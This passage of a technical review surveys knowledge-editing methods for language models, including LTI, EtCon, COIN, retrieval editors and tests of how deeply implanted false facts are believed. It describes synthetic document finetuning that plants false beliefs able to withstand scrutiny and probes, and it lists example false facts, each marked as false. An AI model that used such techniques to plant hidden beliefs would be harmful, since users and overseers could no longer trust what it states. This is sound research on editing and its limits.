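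$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(s_{\text{edit}}\,\|\,s_{\text{read}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{edit}}\,\|\,P_{\text{read}}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

KL measures how far two distributions differ. The first part of the loss compares the representation of the subject's last token, in a layer above the edit, between the edited model and the model that has read the fact. The second part compares their probabilities for the next word, which should help prevent inflated probabilities. If the model that has read the fact gives "Amazon" a probability of 70%, pushing the edited model to 98% increases the loss. The third part is the usual reward for giving the new answer.

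The table shows the average probability of the new answer on EVOKE questions where it is wrong, for GPT-J, in percent.

| Question | Unedited | ROME | ROME with LTI | MEMIT | MEMIT with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different question | 0.6 | 54.2 | 10.2 | 33.5 | 20.0 |
| Chained question | 0.3 | 41.0 | 11.1 | 25.8 | 16.4 |
| Distracting prefix | 4.6 | 26.1 | 8.9 | 18.3 | 11.0 |

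LTI optimizes only on the edit prompt, so these questions fairly test it on prompts it has not seen. It makes the new answer appear much less often where it doesn't belong, but doesn't restore the model's related knowledge. On other questions about the same subject, the correct answer scored higher than the new one in 28.4% of cases with ROME and LTI, up from 6.8% with ROME alone but far below the unedited model's 80.4%. On chained questions, the probability of the correct answer fell slightly, from 18.0% to 17.2%, while the probability of the pre-edit answer rose from 3.7% to 6.4%.

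LTI lowers success on paraphrases by three to four points, measured by a test in which the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that LTI also does little to prevent errors on negated prompts.

STEAM, from Jeong and colleagues, uses facts the model already knows that have the same answer as the edit. It adds an alignment term to the loss that pulls the edited fact's vector towards the vectors of these facts while the editor optimizes the value. With ROME on GPT-J, STEAM raises scores on reasoning questions by less than five points. This gain is small next to LTI's effect on overfitting, though the two papers measure different things.

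### Training on the model's own answers

All the methods so far compute the edit with the correct answer supplied. In use, a model continues from text it has already generated, and an edit can fail when that text leads back to the old fact. EtCon, by Li and colleagues, addresses this by editing the model and then consolidating the edit through training on answers the model generates.

In the editing stage, the unedited model reasons step by step about the question, and the researchers replace its final answer with the new one. They discard reasoning that is logically incompatible with the new answer. The model then trains on the reasoning and answer together, so it learns the fact as the end of an explanation instead of as a bare reply. Only selected MLP layers change. The loss is:

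$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\big)\big]$$

The ratio $r_t$ is the probability of the next training token divided by its probability before the current edit. Once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, raising the token's probability further no longer lowers the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, a token that started at 50% reaches this limit at 60%.

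In the consolidation stage, the model writes several complete answers to each edited question. Each answer earns a reward for being correct, following the required format, containing no extra text, and giving reasoning that agrees with the final answer. The training method, GRPO, makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so GRPO weights the two rewarded answers by 0.75 and the others by −0.25. If all eight earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

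Li and colleagues also added this stage to other editors. The table shows scores before and after consolidation for 1,000 sequential zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edited model generated its answers freely, and another language model judged them.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 → 5.2 | 2.4 → 4.7 | 38.6 → 38.4 |
| FT-M | 16.6 → 62.9 | 15.5 → 52.7 | 29.3 → 24.9 |
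| AlphaEdit | 18.7 → 50.4 | 14.0 → 38.7 | 6.3 → 5.4 |

Consolidation has a large effect after an edit but hardly helps the unedited model, probably because that model almost never writes the new answer and so has no good attempts to reinforce. The full EtCon procedure reached 73.5% efficacy and 63.1% generalization on the same test, only about ten points better than FT-M with consolidation. Most of EtCon's advantage over older editors therefore comes from consolidation. Consolidation can't repair damage done by the edit, as AlphaEdit's specificity shows.

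The results fit those of Gao and colleagues, who found that training on reasoning traces as well as answers protected implausible edits when the model reasoned. But EtCon's second stage trains on the edited questions themselves, and these scores don't measure whether edits withstand a hostile user or a contradicting document. Generating and scoring several reasoned answers per question also takes far more computation than solving for a weight update.

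### Learning a fact from a passage

Another option is to finetune the model on a passage that contains the new fact, the same way it learned its original knowledge. The model may then recall a fact from late in the passage only when the prompt also includes the earlier sentences, a problem that *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* calls context reliance. When the researchers restored the preceding text, with the answer removed, the probability of the right answer recovered almost completely.

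The paper explains this with a simplified model that has two earlier tokens, one relevant and one incidental. The prediction depends on a mixture of the two, so one training step attaches the new answer to the mixture. Suppose both tokens receive equal attention, the training step has size 0.8, and the relevant token is already linked to an old answer with a strength of 0.71. With both tokens present, the new answer scores 0.80 and the old one 0.50. Without the incidental token, the new answer drops to 0.57 and the old one rises to 0.71, so the model reverts to the old answer. The same kind of partial match weakens ROME's edits when the key changes.

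The paper calls context reliance an inherent consequence of gradient-based training, but its proof uses a step size and a strength for the old answer that were chosen to produce this result. If the old answer's strength in the example were 0.5, the new answer would survive. The proof shows how reliance can arise, and the experiments are better evidence that it usually does.

Simple fixes did not work. Splitting the passage into sentences helped later facts slightly but harmed earlier ones, perhaps because pronouns lost their referents. Training on paraphrases of the passage lowered scores throughout. More training steps did not help either. The decline was steeper in larger models, up to 14 billion parameters.

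The paper's remedy, COIN, changes the loss. At each token, it compares the model's prediction from all the preceding text with its prediction from only the last few tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the passage and $k$ is 5 tokens for chat models and 10 for base models. Minimizing the difference teaches the model to recall each fact from the words next to it. The full loss combines this term with the ordinary next-word loss and a penalty on weight changes that would alter the edited layer's output on general text.

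On a set of passages with questions about each fact in order, word-overlap scores fell from the first fact to the last by 41.8% under plain finetuning and by 22.9% with COIN. The table shows overall word overlap with the reference answers (F1, in percent) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Unedited | Finetuning | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence from the passage | 17.6 | 51.8 | 60.2 |
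| Answer a question about the passage | 36.7 | 42.8 | 47.0 |
| Answer a question, second dataset | 17.5 | 36.0 | 44.5 |

The paper's claimed 23.6% improvement in editing success comes from the last row and is a relative gain in word overlap. On the first dataset, COIN gains twice as much on sentence completions as on questions, so it helps most when the prompt resembles the training text.

Such a short window could cause a form of edit overfitting. The last five tokens before a date of birth may be "and he was born on", which doesn't identify anyone, so aligning the two predictions there could teach the model to give one person's birthday for everybody. The paper acknowledges that a fixed window suits some facts badly, but its main check for side effects is a set of general language tests, which would not detect this overfitting. COIN also needs extra passes through the model during training.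 Synthetic document finetuning instead places the claim in many different training documents.

### How unfamiliar were the test prompts?

A technique trained on only one kind of prompt may fail on another, so how much the test prompts differ from the training prompts matters as much as the size of the improvement.

| Remedy | Text used to make the edit | Least similar test |
|---|---|---|
| CoRE | Edit prompt after the subject and both answers | Sentences with related words, in the user's message |
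| Robust-key pathway | Alternative names, shuffled names, long unrelated text | New examples of the same three kinds |
| SUIT | Edit prompt | CHED sentences |
| LTI | Edit prompt after random prefixes | Chained questions and other questions about the subject |
| EtCon | Edited question with written reasoning | Reworded and chained questions |
| COIN | Whole passage | Questions without the passage, and chained questions |

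By this standard, CoRE has the best evidence of resisting distracting text, and LTI has the best evidence of reducing wrong repetitions of the new answer. Neither result shows how well an edit would hold up after a long article that supports the old fact. Training a model to resist such articles would need care, because a model that learned to keep answering "Amazon" whatever the article said would score well but be less useful.

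## Are facts supplied in the prompt more robust than weight edits?

Putting a new fact in the prompt avoids the problem of matching keys, because the fact is available to the model however the user words the question. But the model may give more weight to something else in the prompt, such as a user's objection, or the right fact may never reach the prompt. Researchers usually supply the fact themselves when they test in-context editing, while a working system has to find it among all its stored edits or determine that none of them applies. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026), a paper on weight editing, lists dependence on retrieval and limited prompt length among the weaknesses of in-context editing.

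A weight edit is always present, but its effect depends on how closely the new prompt's key (an internal activation vector) matches the one stored with the edit. SERAC and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged, but they also fail if they don't match the question to a stored edit.

### Why IKE scores 99.7% in one study and 0.4% in another

IKE, which puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt, held up best in the passages and dialogues that Ma and colleagues tested. Park and colleagues, whose test differed in several ways, found that IKE almost never worked, even with no distracting text, and left it out of their main results.

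| | Ma and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Edits | One at a time | 1,000 |
| Text scored | First sentence | Up to 50 tokens |
| Requirement | New answer appears | New answer appears, old answer does not |
| IKE's success on the edit prompt | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The scoring rule seems to explain only part of the difference between the two studies. IKE's score rose to 68.8% when Park and colleagues required only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. Ma and colleagues also scored generated text, and they counted how often it contained the old answer. After a related passage, IKE gave the new answer in 93.2% of replies, and the old one appeared in 8.2%. Even if every reply with the old answer also contained the new one, rejecting those replies would lower the score only to 85.0%. The loss could be somewhat larger,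 because Ma and colleagues did not count old answers after phrases such as "instead of".

A 50-token output also gives the old answer more chances to appear. Judging 50 tokens instead of ten seemed to lower MEMIT's score after a distracting word by about 14 points. A similar drop would still leave IKE's score far above zero.

The remaining possible explanations are the number of edits and how the facts were put in the prompt. Park and colleagues do not specify which of the 1,000 facts IKE's prompt contained for each question. The relevant facts were probably there when they measured probabilities, because IKE favored the new answer on most edit prompts and still passed 80.3% of the specificity prompts. In generated text, however, IKE did worse than the unedited model, which succeeded 1.3% of the time. IKE still passed 37.7% of specificity prompts there, compared with 48.1% for the unedited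 model, so its output was not simply broken.

Park and colleagues used different software to generate text than to measure probabilities, so the new facts may not have reached the model properly during generation. Sample outputs would show whether they did. Without them, the 0.4% result is poor evidence that supplied facts stop working when there are many of them.

In the tests by Ma and colleagues, IKE's scores dropped sharply when prompts expressed doubt. It was also less robust on zsRE than its CounterFact scores suggest. On zsRE, it scored 58.7% on fill-in-the-blank questions preceded by a related passage, and adding an unrelated passage lowered this to 33.0%.

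### When a memory does not recognize the question

Ma and colleagues had a language model expand each short prompt into a fuller fill-in-the-blank sentence, often with the blank in the middle. SERAC's success fell from 100% on direct prompts to 1.4% on these sentences because its classifier didn't match them to the stored edits.

On these sentences, SERAC gave the new answer 1.4% of the time and the old one 28.6% of the time, almost the same as the unedited model on direct prompts (1.1% and 31.8%). The original model therefore probably completed most of them. Ma and colleagues suggest that SERAC could match IKE if its classifier were perfect. That may be too optimistic, because the model that answers recognized questions has only 160 million parameters and would have to complete these sentences itself.

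Making the classifier more permissive would not be enough. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) tested SERAC with 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on only 65.1% of paraphrases and changed the answers to 62.8% of prompts that no edit should have affected.

GRACE stores the vector that the edit prompt produces at one layer, together with a radius. If a later prompt's vector falls within that radius, GRACE substitutes a stored vector that leads to the new answer. But the distance between two prompts' vectors depends heavily on the words they share. Rizwan and colleagues give the example of the edit prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The same sentence about Portsmouth can be closer to it than the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", so a radius large enough to include the paraphrase would also include the Portsmouth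 prompt.

With a very small radius, GRACE succeeded on every CounterFact edit prompt in Llama-2-7B but on only 0.2% of paraphrases, and it left 99.7% of irrelevant prompts unchanged. A larger radius is risky because irrelevant prompts can share wording with the edit prompt, but this overlap doesn't explain every missed paraphrase. At layer 2 of this model, the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit prompt than the paraphrase was in 11% of cases, though this happened more often in the middle layers of most models.

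Rizwan and colleagues' remedy, PENME, trains a small network to move paraphrases closer to the edit and similar-looking prompts further away. On the same model and dataset, it succeeded on 90.6% of paraphrases and left the answers to 86.9% of irrelevant prompts unchanged. When they trained the network on a different set of edits, the figures were 81.8% and 87.1%, so the improvement isn't limited to edits seen in training. In these tests, PENME returns the stored answer word for word. If that answer is "Amazon", it could answer a reworded question about Tim Cook's employer, but not a question about the city where that employer is based.

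### Ignoring facts that do not apply

A system can instead retrieve several facts as text and let the model decide whether to use them. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this idea, called EREN. It keeps edits as sentences in a notebook and retrieves the five closest to each question. The model, FLAN-T5-XL, reads them and can label the question unanswerable, in which case it tries again without the notes.

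On questions adapted from CounterFact, EREN correctly answered 96.9% of those covered by an edit and kept its original answer to 96.8% of the others, some of which asked something different about the edited subject. Without the relevance check, the same model scored 98.4% on edited facts but kept only 24.5% of its other answers. The check reduced success on edited facts more when the task was to judge statements true or false, from 90.9% to 81.5%, probably because the model rejected some relevant notes.

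Chained questions are harder, since the model has to select the right facts and combine them with its own knowledge. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write out four stages before answering. Their method, Reason-KE, works like this for a question about the city where Tim Cook's employer is based:

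1. Acknowledge the supplied facts, such as Cook working for Amazon and the Eiffel Tower being in Rome.
2. Determine which of them are relevant to the question.
3. Apply the fact about Cook and ignore the one about the tower.
4. Reason from Amazon to Seattle.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 3,000 MQuAKE questions that chain two to four facts. RAE is a retrieval method that prunes redundant facts, and EditCoT is an iterative in-context method. Reason-KE++ is a later version of Reason-KE.

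| Method | All questions, no distractors | All questions, four distractors | Four-fact questions, no distractors | Four-fact questions, four distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 8.8 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| EditCoT | 62.6 | 33.9 | 67.5 | 30.1 |
| RAE | 78.8 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 60.2 |
| Reason-KE | 93.8 | 87.5 | 95.6 | 81.1 |
| Reason-KE++ | 98.4 | 93.4 | 98.8 | 88.0 |

The paper's hardest setting is called "four distractors", but the text and a figure caption give different numbers for how many irrelevant facts it adds to a question.

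Most of Reason-KE's resistance to distractors comes from the written reasoning. A model trained to give only the answer scored 92.0% without distractors and 38.4% with four. Removing examples with distractors from the training data lowered Reason-KE's score with four distractors only from 87.5% to 86.2%.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying answers from the supplied facts. In 1,852 of the 3,000 questions, one of those facts contains the final answer. Adding four distractors lowered accuracy on these questions only from 97.1% to 96.7%. They take this as evidence against copying. But judging by the overall scores, accuracy on the other 1,148 questions fell from about 89% to 73%. Almost all of the drop was therefore on questions whose answer was not in the prompt, where the model had to supply the last step from memory.

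In their follow-up, *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that Reason-KE could also skip a supplied fact and use a familiar association instead, such as going from NASA to Houston despite an edit that ruled this out. Reason-KE++ uses reinforcement learning to reward correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Rewarding only the final answer improved accuracy, but the model's reasoning had the right number of steps only 19% of the time.

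Both versions had the necessary facts in the prompt, so these scores do not include retrieval failures. The distractors were also irrelevant rather than contradictory, which makes them easier to ignore than an article that supports the old answer.

### How retrieval compares with weight edits

In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) propose a retrieval method called Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). It retrieves the stored texts closest to a question, uses the model to check whether they are relevant, and adds them to the prompt only if they are. The model needs no extra training.

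All three researchers also worked on *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, which compared SCR with weight and memory editors on newer models. The table shows results on zsRE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before it answers. The models gave free-form answers, which another language model judged. "Related questions" use other names for the subject, reverse the fact or require further reasoning from it.

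| Editor | Single edits, edit prompt | Single edits, paraphrase | Sequential edits, edit prompt | Sequential edits, paraphrase | Sequential edits, related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 24 | 46 | 35 | 7.6 |
| WISE | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| GRACE | 31 | 3 | 38 | 3 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85 | 84 | 90 | 90 | 45.3 |

SCR's lead is too large to be chance, although the whole-number scores suggest a sample of only about 100 edits. Its success rate is the same or nearly the same on paraphrases as on the edit prompt, and it does not decline as edits accumulate. It is much less reliable on related questions, failing more than half the time. AlphaEdit's scores were higher on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 69.5% on the edit prompt and 55.5% on paraphrases after sequential edits, but SCR beat it there too.

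A separate benchmark study, *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), supports this result. It applied large numbers of factual updates to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Retrieval far outperformed ROME, MEMIT and WISE, though it required more computation to answer questions.

Methods that retrieve text have this advantage, but not all external-memory methods do. *PRISM Edit* (2026) reports that its own weight editor outperformed two external-memory methods, GRACE and WISE, most consistently on measures that include paraphrases. In the table, the weight editor AlphaEdit also scores higher than GRACE on paraphrases.

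Weight edits hold up somewhat better than prompt-based IKE when a user objects, although both often fail. In *Believe It or Not*'s tests on Llama 3.3 70B, facts in a system prompt carried over to related tasks far better than facts edited into the weights with AlphaEdit, but both methods failed when the model had to scrutinize or defend the claim.

The comparisons that favor SCR use short questions with no conversation before them. A long chat would make retrieval harder, especially if the user's last message refers to Tim Cook only as "he". But in a chat, a retrieval system could also insert the fact again after the user objects, which IKE had no chance to do in the doubt test. None of these studies tests whether that would restore the new answer.

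## Do edits change what a model believes?

A model with the Tim Cook edit may answer "Amazon" without relying on that fact anywhere else. Asking whether the edit changed the model's belief means asking whether the model uses the new fact to plan, estimate and argue in the same way it uses facts it learned in training. Researchers can test this without deciding whether language models have beliefs in the way people do.

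### What would count as a belief

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) borrow a modest definition of belief from philosophy. Daniel Dennett argued that if the logic of belief correctly predicts what a raccoon will do, we might as well call the raccoon's inner state a belief. On this view, a belief is a state that carries information and can combine with goals and other information to guide behavior. Anything that has beliefs should respond to new information and show some logical consistency. These properties come in degrees, and a very strict standard would not count much of what people sincerely say as belief.

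Hase and colleagues turned the definition into tests. A model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "Vipers are vertebrates" and "A viper has a brain". Models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, were consistent across paraphrases less than 70% of the time. When the researchers changed one belief at a time and recorded which others changed with it, many of the links made no sense. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict a model's outputs better as capability rises.

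Behavior alone can't show whether a model believes something or only acts as if it does, so some researchers look for belief inside the network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the four standards for an internal state that represents belief. Uniformity means that the model represents truth the same way across subjects, such as geography and cooking. Coherence alone is weak evidence of belief, because many internal patterns roughly obey the rules of probability. The standards also apply to the tools that researchers use, since a truth detector that fails on ordinary facts can't be relied on for edited ones.

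An edited fact looks like a belief if it survives rewording, the model uses it in reasoning, it withstands weak challenges, and its internal representation resembles those of other facts the model accepts. The challenges have to be weak because a reasonable model should revise its beliefs when given strong evidence.

### An edit does not specify what else should change

Reasoning from a new fact is difficult to score because an edit supplies one statement and doesn't specify which other beliefs should change with it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should incorporate new information.

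Suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing. Similarly, if an edit moves Harry Potter to Ilvermorny, either he belongs to a different house or Gryffindor is now a house at Ilvermorny. Both versions are consistent, but a benchmark that lists only one as correct will count the other as a failure.

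What a model should conclude from an edit also depends on what it already believes. For example, seeing a green apple logically gives slight support to the claim that all ravens are black, because the apple is one more non-black thing that is not a raven. How much support depends on how many unseen objects one thinks there are. So a strange inference after an edit could be a faulty update or could follow sensibly from another belief. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked models' background beliefs.

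Edits also give a model a new fact without a source or a surrounding conversation. A person who read that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so. The more extreme the edit, the harder it is to say what would follow from it. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and called it rock.

Even in simple cases, it can be hard to decide which other beliefs an edit should change. The 2021 paper used "A viper is venomous" as a statement that should stay the same when a model's belief about whether vipers are vertebrates changes. The 2024 paper points out that learning whether an animal is a vertebrate should change one's confidence that it is venomous, though it is hard to say by how much.

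Hase, Hofweber and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that a related statement should have. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from these values, and edits carried over poorly to related facts. A limitation of this method is that its artificial world is far simpler than what a chatbot has learned.

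### Three ways to implant 24 false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by implanting each false fact along with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. If the false fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description could specify whether the length of the year would change.

They used 24 false facts of four kinds. The cutoff is the date when the model's training data ends.

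| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers recommend 450°F for cakes (the usual figure is 350°F) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

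The researchers implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they split each fact's description into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, and the researchers trained Llama on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

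Belief depth, a measure of an edit's success, has three parts: how widely the model applies the edited fact, how well the fact withstands pressure, and how closely its internal representation resembles that of genuine knowledge.

### Using the fact without being asked about it

To see how widely a model applied the cake fact, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The fact affects the budget only because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the fact or the true one, and skipped unclear answers.

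Prompted and finetuned models usually used the false fact, even several steps away from it, although both did worse with egregious facts in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect or consequence of the story without the rest.

Some of this success may be recall instead of inference. One false story claims that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked the finetuned model to improve a trading program and mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders at certain percentages. The model cited 2018 research by a Dr. Elena Marconi, who appears in the story. This shows that the model can recall the story in an unfamiliar kind of task, but not that it worked out a new consequence. The rough numerical estimates are better evidence of inference.

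Facts from finetuning also survived changes that cause many weight edits to fail. The finetuning documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answer about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. By contrast, ROME edits made in English often failed in other languages in tests by Verma and colleagues. Surrounding the question with up to ten distracting clauses also made no difference to the finetuned models.

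### Scrutiny, argument and longer reasoning

Prompting and finetuning gave similar results until the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. When asked about the Kansas vote, the finetuned model still gave the false result, that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the true result, that it had failed. Across the 24 facts, this instruction lowered belief in the false claims only slightly after finetuning but substantially after prompting.

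Finetuned models also held their position in debate and often tried to persuade the opponent with details from the story. When asked to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, they usually missed it unless the fact was egregiously false. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text about it. This makes it hard to give a single answer on whether the model believes the law.

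Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and had it think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in those facts, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning undid most of ROME's edits to the same model. The two studies used different facts, but the difference in their results is too large to dismiss. However, current models may never have learned to use extra thinking time to question their assumptions, which would make long reasoning a weaker test of implanted beliefs than it seems.

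To test whether the finetuned model was playing a role, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when also told to scrutinize its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model abandoned subtle false facts and false events from before the cutoff far more readily than the finetuned model did. This is good evidence against simple pretense. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that role-play remains a worry with finetuned beliefs, and that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is essentially as hard as checking any other belief.

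### What truth probes detect

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vector $h$ after a statement and estimates whether the model represents the statement as true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on 200 statements that put real things in the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company or a plant. They confirmed that the probes also worked on other simple facts. An implanted fact passed only if the probe labeled the false version true and the true version false.

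Most facts, except for the most egregious, passed the test after either prompting or finetuning. Prompted models drop these facts under mild pressure, so passing is weak evidence of belief.

In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction in the model's vectors that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probes recognized most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the model's training cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

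The result for events before the cutoff is more impressive, because for later events the model had no contrary knowledge to override and so may not have represented the story as false. Even when the probe detects a false story, this does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contain unusually many words for surprise, and the probe relied partly on a feature that responds to things being normal, so it may have picked up the documents' style instead of a judgment about their truth.

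### Which facts and documents work

Edits tend to work better when the model already found the new fact plausible. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of how well the edit worked. The model's ratings of the fact's plausibility predicted this less well.

The documents' most important features were that they agreed with the story and stated the fact directly. Their realism and the apparent authority of the people they quoted mattered little. A notice at the top saying that the document was false reduced belief only for egregious facts. Training on chats in which the model was told to pretend did prevent belief, perhaps because the model learned the fact as part of a role.

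With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, documents that only paraphrased the story worked about as well as varied ones on direct questions, but much worse when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere. An edit can therefore do equally well on the usual tests whether or not it connects to the rest of what the model knows.

### Is the comparison fair to weight editors?

The documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens, while AlphaEdit received a list of short claims. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers gave AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim, but its results did not consistently improve.

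That check does not make the comparison equal, because AlphaEdit suits a simple fact like "Tim Cook works for Amazon" better than a story about a referendum. If the subject is a long phrase, the vector at its last token also contains information about the words before it. If the phrase is too short, as in "the amendment", the claims do not join into one story. The experiment shows that AlphaEdit is bad at implanting stories, but reveals less about how deeply it can implant one simple fact.

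Document finetuning also needs a lot of text. Models usually came to believe a fact only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, so with a few hundred documents finetuning might have done no better than AlphaEdit. The size of the weight change is a less likely explanation for its advantage over AlphaEdit. Finetuning still worked when each change was restricted to rank one, the simplest kind of matrix change and the kind ROME makes, although it then needed ten passes through the documents instead of one.

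A fairer experiment would apply the same belief tests to simple facts, such as those in CounterFact, and vary the number of documents, starting with a few. It would show whether how deeply the model holds a belief depends on the method or on the amount and variety of text. The imbalance matters less to someone deciding whether to trust an ordinary weight edit, because ordinary edits use one sentence.

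### Altered completions or partial beliefs?

Weight editors may change only how a model completes certain sentences. AlphaEdit's failures here support this interpretation, as do surface compliance and the findings that edited models repeat the new answer after "not" and retain the old fact.

The other interpretation is that belief comes in degrees and that some edits partly change what a model believes. ROME edits work on many paraphrases, and on GPT-J they made the right answers to chained questions somewhat more probable. Unedited models fail some of the same tests that edited models do, repeating answers after a negation and abandoning correct answers under pressure. The model with two attitudes to gravity also fits this view.

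Treating belief as a matter of degree fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no answer, but methods that edit a model's weights still fall short. They do fairly well on rewording, the easiest of the four standards, but usually poorly on reasoning and resistance to challenge.

### Later tests of document finetuning

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) repeated many of the belief-depth tests on Qwen3-8B with stricter scoring. A response counted only if the model acted on the false fact without attributing it to the prompt. The unedited model, with the fact in its prompt, scored 9% on simple questions because it nearly always named its source when it went along with the fact. A model can believe a fact and still name its source, so this rule can underrate prompting. Models finetuned on documents about a single fact again did best when the user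 objected or asked a question that assumed the truth.

The researchers also trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, placing a prompt that stated the fact before each document. When the prompt contained a new false fact, this model scored 65% on the simple questions after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. A prompted fact can therefore behave much more like a belief if the model has learned to treat prompts that way, though objections still dislodged the prompted fact more easily than a finetuned one.

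Sutradhar and Roger used a refinement of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the models' middle layers. In the unedited model, these words appeared well above the normal level when the prompt contained a false fact. This seems to conflict with the results from probes in Llama, which classified most prompted facts as true. However, the models and methods differ, and Sutradhar and Roger had the unedited model read confident answers written by the trained one, which may have provoked more signs of disagreement.

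Document finetuning can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing fictitious AI behaviors and asked it whether various people, companies and substances were real. Their alternative, grafting, finetunes the model from before chat training, then adds the resulting weight change to the chat model. The table shows the average probability of "real", in percent, for things invented in the documents. It also shows how far real things scored above unrelated inventions and famous fiction.

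| Model | Things invented in the documents | Lead over unrelated inventions | Lead over famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.1 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Finetuned chat model | 95.1 | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| Grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 | 63.0 |

The finetuned model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Some apparent belief in an implanted fact could therefore come from a general tendency to accept invented things as real. Slocum and colleagues began each document with a fixed tag, which probably made this effect smaller in their models, since Nutter and colleagues found that such a tag removes much of it. In a separate test on five false facts, grafting implanted the facts somewhat less strongly than ordinary finetuning (82% against 93%) but avoided 73% of the confusion about invented things.

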